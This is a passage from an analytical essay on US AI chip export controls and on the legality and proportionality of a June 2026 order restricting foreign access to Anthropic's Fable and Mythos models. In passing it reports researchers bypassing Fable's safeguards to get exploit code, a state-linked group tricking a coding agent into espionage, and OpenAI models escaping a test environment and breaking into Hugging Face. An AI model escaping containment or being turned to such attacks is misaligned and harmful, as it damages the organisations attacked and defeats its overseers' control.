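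He did not side firmly with the officials who wanted it, either. Raw Story's *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks* (2026) reports that he helped Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive that same week, after Huang had resigned earlier in the month over a scandal connected with Megaspeed.

### The case for adjusting and selling

Defenders of this record point out that export controls have always changed. In 1999 the Clinton administration raised the licensing threshold for computers sold to civilian buyers in China from 7,000 to 12,300 million operations a second, because ordinary computers were getting faster and the old limit would soon have covered machines that anyone could buy. Defenders can make a similar case for the H200, which is a generation behind Blackwell, but the government did not ask computer makers for a share of their sales in 1999.

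A second defence is that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American ones. Caputo and Curi report that Huang persuaded Trump and Lutnick that sales of weaker chips discourage China from developing its own. This would be a real security reason if it worked, but Beijing's import limits on the H20 and H200 count against it. The argument also fits badly with the charges, because a government that wanted Chinese developers to stay with American chips would try to make them cheaper, and a 25 per cent tariff raises their price.

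The best defence is that a graded policy may be more proportionate than a ban. China would get useful chips for ordinary business, but not the most powerful ones. Avoiding a trade war is also a legitimate aim, particularly between two nuclear-armed states. Lutnick may have been right that the consequences of acting against Megaspeed would have been too serious. This defence supports licensing some sales and checking customers, but it does not explain the tariff or a cap tied to American demand.

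### Bad faith, changed judgment and mixed motives

A control is imposed in bad faith if officials don't believe in the danger they cite. The H20 control comes closest, since within three months two cabinet members were describing it as part of a trade deal. However, concern about the chip predated the trade war, as the leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had asked for limits on it in January 2025. Officials can also bargain with a measure they adopted for a good reason. Documents showing that BIS stopped the sales to have something to give back would prove bad faith.

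The H200 decision looks more like a changed judgment about security. BIS published a rule with conditions, and the administration kept the Blackwell chips out of it. Yet Trump announced the change after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia, which stood to profit. The administration also imposed a tariff, though it could have licensed the chip without one if it had only decided that the chip was safe enough.

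Mixed motives explain most of the rest. The affiliates rule addressed a real gap in the Entity List, but the administration gave it up for a truce it valued more. In November 2026 some of the president's advisers accepted the risk of Chinese retaliation to get tighter controls, which they would have been unlikely to do if security were only a pretext. Others thought good relations and sales mattered more. It is unclear how the WTO's good-faith test applies to a government that has both security reasons and diplomatic or commercial ones, and the public record does not show which mattered more to Trump.

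The evidence also differs between controls. The restrictions on the most advanced chips lasted through the truce and three Trump–Xi meetings in 2026, so the security explanation for them remains credible. That explanation is much weaker for the H20 controls and the affiliates rule, which Washington used in bargaining.

Whether the controls are security measures or bargaining tools matters to the countries that help enforce them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable American position to plan around. The United States now expects Malaysia to watch what Chinese companies rent in Johor, although it has approved direct sales of H200s to ByteDance. Malaysia could fairly ask the United States to promise not to trade the rule away once Malaysian companies have paid to comply with it.

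## Can a government lawfully restrict access to a frontier model?

A customs officer can stop a chip at a port, but can't stop a copied file or an answer sent over the internet. The United States has still tried to control both the weights of frontier models and their use. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the control on weights, and the Commerce Department withdrew its order controlling use after 18 days.

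### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of some closed models to the Commerce Control List, as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could use an exception to the licence requirement, as long as the weights did not go to a country under a US arms embargo.

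The entry did not cover open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the threshold, because restricting a closed model achieves little when a better one is freely available. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt.

Lawyers have few doubts about the government's power to control model weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so controlling them does not restrict those customers' access. The Commerce Department therefore needed a different legal basis in June 2026, when it decided to stop foreigners from using two models.

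### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who use it to find and fix software flaws.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. As Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out, the scheme was voluntary, and the White House had said it was not imposing compulsory licensing.

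Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw.

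At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

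On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. The letter therefore restored access first to the model with fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the government worried mainly about who was using the technology. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found.

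Lutnick wrote in his third letter, dated 30 June, that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available again worldwide the next day. Mythos returned to a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the statute and the regulation that the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain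 countries, including China and Russia.

The statute seems to suit a new and powerful technology, but section 4817 also sets out how the government should identify such technologies. It calls for an interagency process with a public comment period, and the process must consider whether other countries are also developing the technology. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Is-informed letters in general may not need such a review, but that position is harder to reconcile with section 4817, which this letter cited, unless the government had already identified such models through the required process.

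The regulation concerns military intelligence in a few named countries, so it is a poor match for an order that required Anthropic to get a licence to serve any foreign person, even a schoolteacher in Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supports a risk from foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the provision against all foreign persons, whatever their country or purpose.

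The government had a practical reason to restrict access beyond those countries. A ban confined to China would have been easy to evade, because Chinese companies have allegedly used middlemen to hide where their requests come from. That risk would justify making Anthropic check its customers more carefully, but it does not change what the regulation covers.

### What crosses the border

Both grounds also assume that a foreigner who uses a model receives an export. Suppose a paralegal in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract. The request goes to a data centre in the United States and a few paragraphs of text come back, but the model's weights stay in the data centre.

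BIS had long treated this kind of use as outside its rules. Under its advisory opinions on rented computing power, a foreigner could also use hosted software remotely without an export taking place, provided the user received no code or controlled technology. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

The case is weaker still for a foreigner inside the United States. Export law covers some transfers on American soil, called deemed exports. For example, showing controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in Seattle counts as an export to Brazil. But the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code.

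The Commerce Department could respond that enough of a model's answers amount to a copy of it, because a user can train another model on them, a process called distillation. This argument has some force, since US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation on a huge scale. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of such laborious copying does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

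Under a narrower theory, some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A summary of a contract does not meet that definition, but working code for breaking into a power station might. Rozenshtein thinks this theory could arguably cover dangerous answers. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could. The letter also did not specify which controlled items the models might help someone make.

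Congress has considered giving BIS the power that the letter assumed. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, and the bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the authority. The bill is evidence of this but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt. BIS took a more cautious route in its November 2026 rule on rented chips, which restricts the supply of chips to data centres rather than declaring remote use an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

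Together, the objections suggest that the order went beyond what the statute allows for ordinary users, most clearly for those already in the United States. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, DC, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the statutes and asking the judge to cancel it. Legion also argued on free-speech grounds that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some kinds of trade sanction.

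Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

Any later plaintiff will face two obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the law under which courts ordinarily review agencies' decisions, so a plaintiff can mainly argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The government can also withdraw an order before a judge rules, which may end the case. Courts sometimes still hear disputes that recur but end too soon for a ruling, though the plaintiff has to keep litigating after the harm has stopped.

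### The government's case

The order responded to a real danger. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so a serious hole in them would let anyone use those abilities.

Attackers had already used a weaker model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked the company's coding agent into running a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with humans stepping in at a few points. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the agent sometimes invented results.

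Officials also had reason to act before they had all the facts. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. Public rule-making takes months, while an is-informed letter takes effect the same evening. The government also adjusted quickly, exempting some users after two weeks and everyone after eighteen days. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

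### The order against the six conditions

The order is weakest under US law, whereas the chip controls rest on clear powers in US law but probably break trade rules unless the security exception excuses them. International law offers foreigners little help against the order, because after the Nicaragua ruling they would need a treaty to rely on, and none fits well. The GATT covers goods, and the WTO's agreement on services mainly protects foreign sellers, not foreign buyers. The order also treated every foreign country alike, so none could complain that the United States had favoured another. If Congress gave BIS the power, a similar order would have a fairly strong legal basis under both US and international law.

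Models that can break into banks are a serious threat, but it is much less clear that this flaw was. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried could write the same attack code, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the tests, and the government has published nothing to contradict it.

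How much Anthropic's evidence matters depends on the theory used to justify the control. Hoefer distinguishes restricting a model for its incremental risk, meaning what it adds to what an adversary can already get, from restricting it for its capability, where a dangerous ability is enough. The evidence is nearly decisive under the first approach and almost irrelevant under the second. The capability approach is simpler to apply, but it could justify banning almost any frontier model, because nearly all of them have some dangerous ability. The law leans towards incremental risk. Section 4817 takes development abroad into account, and the January 2025 rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones.

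No other government had agreed to the order, and at first it did not exempt allies. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks Europeans should not see the episode as a deliberate "kill switch" used against allies. He accepts that the concern may have been legitimate and the response disproportionate. His view seems right, since Americans lost access to the models too. But it does not resolve Macron's worry about relying on a supply that Washington can stop for its own reasons.

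Woodward and Rogoyski compare restricting access to a frontier model with restricting satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, until 2000, and even after that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

**Proportionality.** The order stopped people from using the Amazon technique on Fable for about two and a half weeks, although anyone could apparently get the same results from other models. But it also forced businesses that had built Fable into their work to stop mid-task. Organisations that used Mythos to protect their own software, including some that defend critical infrastructure in the United States, lost it for two weeks.

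The ban on foreign employees was especially hard to defend, because it could keep out the people needed to fix the flaw. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading US laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban excludes most of their engineers. This overstates the ban's reach, because export law does not count citizens and permanent residents as foreign persons. The ban would still have applied to engineers on work visas, and the government exempted them on 26 June.

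The government could have exempted Anthropic's staff from the start, given the company a few days to block the technique, or limited foreign access to customers whose identity Anthropic had checked. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to act, a milder approach had already failed, and a short suspension is easier to justify. The order had a large advantage over a control on weights because it was reversible. Customers got back the same service, except that a classifier now blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

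An order restricting foreign customers also fails to address dangers inside the laboratories. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running the models itself, with reduced safeguards, and the incident did not depend on foreign access.

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the administration bears on whether the government issued the June order in good faith. The two were already fighting in court by then. Anthropic had tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February and March 2026, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions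 for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record for those measures as "slim". After the June order, Hegseth said it showed the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company.

Other reports give different motives. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Hoefer cites a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised this with the company.

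There is also evidence against a vendetta. The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's own investors. Later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause its release. A policy of asking first and ordering only after a refusal would explain why the government treated the two companies differently. The government also lifted the order once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to punish the company.

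Hegseth's remark shows that at least one cabinet member welcomed the harm to Anthropic, but the letter came from another department. On the public evidence, the order looks more like a hasty security measure, taken by officials who disliked the company, than a pretext.

**Reasons open to review.** The order is weakest on this requirement. The letter was private, gave no details of the danger and set no test for lifting the ban. Customers learned its wording only because Bloomberg published it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS normally uses such letters to stop sales to particular buyers suspected of helping weapons programmes. A supplier can comply with that kind of letter without shutting down its business, and the secrecy may protect an investigation. Secrecy is much harder to defend when hundreds of millions of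 people could use the product.

Kessler told Congress that BIS had acted on an "evaluation of the risks", and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the assessment work. The department has not published an assessment that would justify the ban. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government owes the public an explanation of why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

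The threat of another letter now backs the voluntary scheme. When asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal". HSF Kramer (2026) accordingly puts "voluntary" in quotation marks. A company deciding whether to release a model has to guess what officials will accept, because there is no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

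Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for that power, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. A statute could allow an emergency suspension of, say, two weeks, and then require the government to publish its reasons and defend them before a judge. Such a statute would have permitted most of what the Commerce Department did in June. The department could also improve its controls without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS, the department's export-control bureau, publish technical limits that apply to every developer, using a holding category in its control list, entry 0Y521.

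### Models that anyone can download

An order like the one in June works because a company can switch off its model, which nobody can do to an open-weight model. On 13 June, the day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download and run it anywhere. A Japanese laboratory promised frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present these releases as responses to the order. Nobody trains such a model overnight, so the order probably changed the companies' advertising more than their products.

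A month later, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights within days. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured how well it could attack computer systems:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of a program, in 41 tasks based on recent flaws in browser software | 0 tasks | About 20 tasks |
| Average progress through a simulated attack on a company network, out of 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
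| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got such results from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker could therefore choose between a stronger model that mostly refuses and a weaker one that mostly complies.

These results suggest that restricting a closed model can keep the most dangerous abilities from attackers, but only until open models catch up, which has so far taken months. A restriction is easiest to justify soon after release and for abilities that no open model has. If Anthropic's account of Kimi K2.7 is correct, the flaw Amazon found did not involve such an ability.

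The United States could forbid its own developers to publish weights, but it would have to do so before release. In the 1990s it tried to contain strong encryption software by classing it as a munition. Programmers spread the methods through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Frontier models are harder to reproduce than encryption, because training one takes a very large number of chips.

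Running a finished model takes far fewer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Compressed to four bits each, they fill about 1,400 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5

Eighteen H100s could therefore hold the model, with a few more for working memory. That is a small fraction of the roughly 760 that a Chinese company can rent at one data centre before the November 2026 rule applies. Chip controls may delay the next open model, but they can do very little to stop people from running models that are already online.

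### China's limits on releasing models

China requires developers to pass a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering them to the Chinese public. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that a country can review models in advance and still have a fast-moving industry. The comparison is fair on speed, but the Chinese review is also a tool of censorship, and publishing a rule does not provide an independent check on the officials who apply it.

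The filing requirement covers services for the public in China, so it does not stop a company from posting weights for foreigners to download. Export controls give China a legal way to do that. Since 2020, some AI methods have required an export licence, including the kind of personalised recommendation that TikTok uses. Beijing has not used such controls to stop the leading open-weight releases, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026.

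Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this could change, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A government that turned to Chinese models after June could keep running any it had already downloaded, but it would have no right to the next version.
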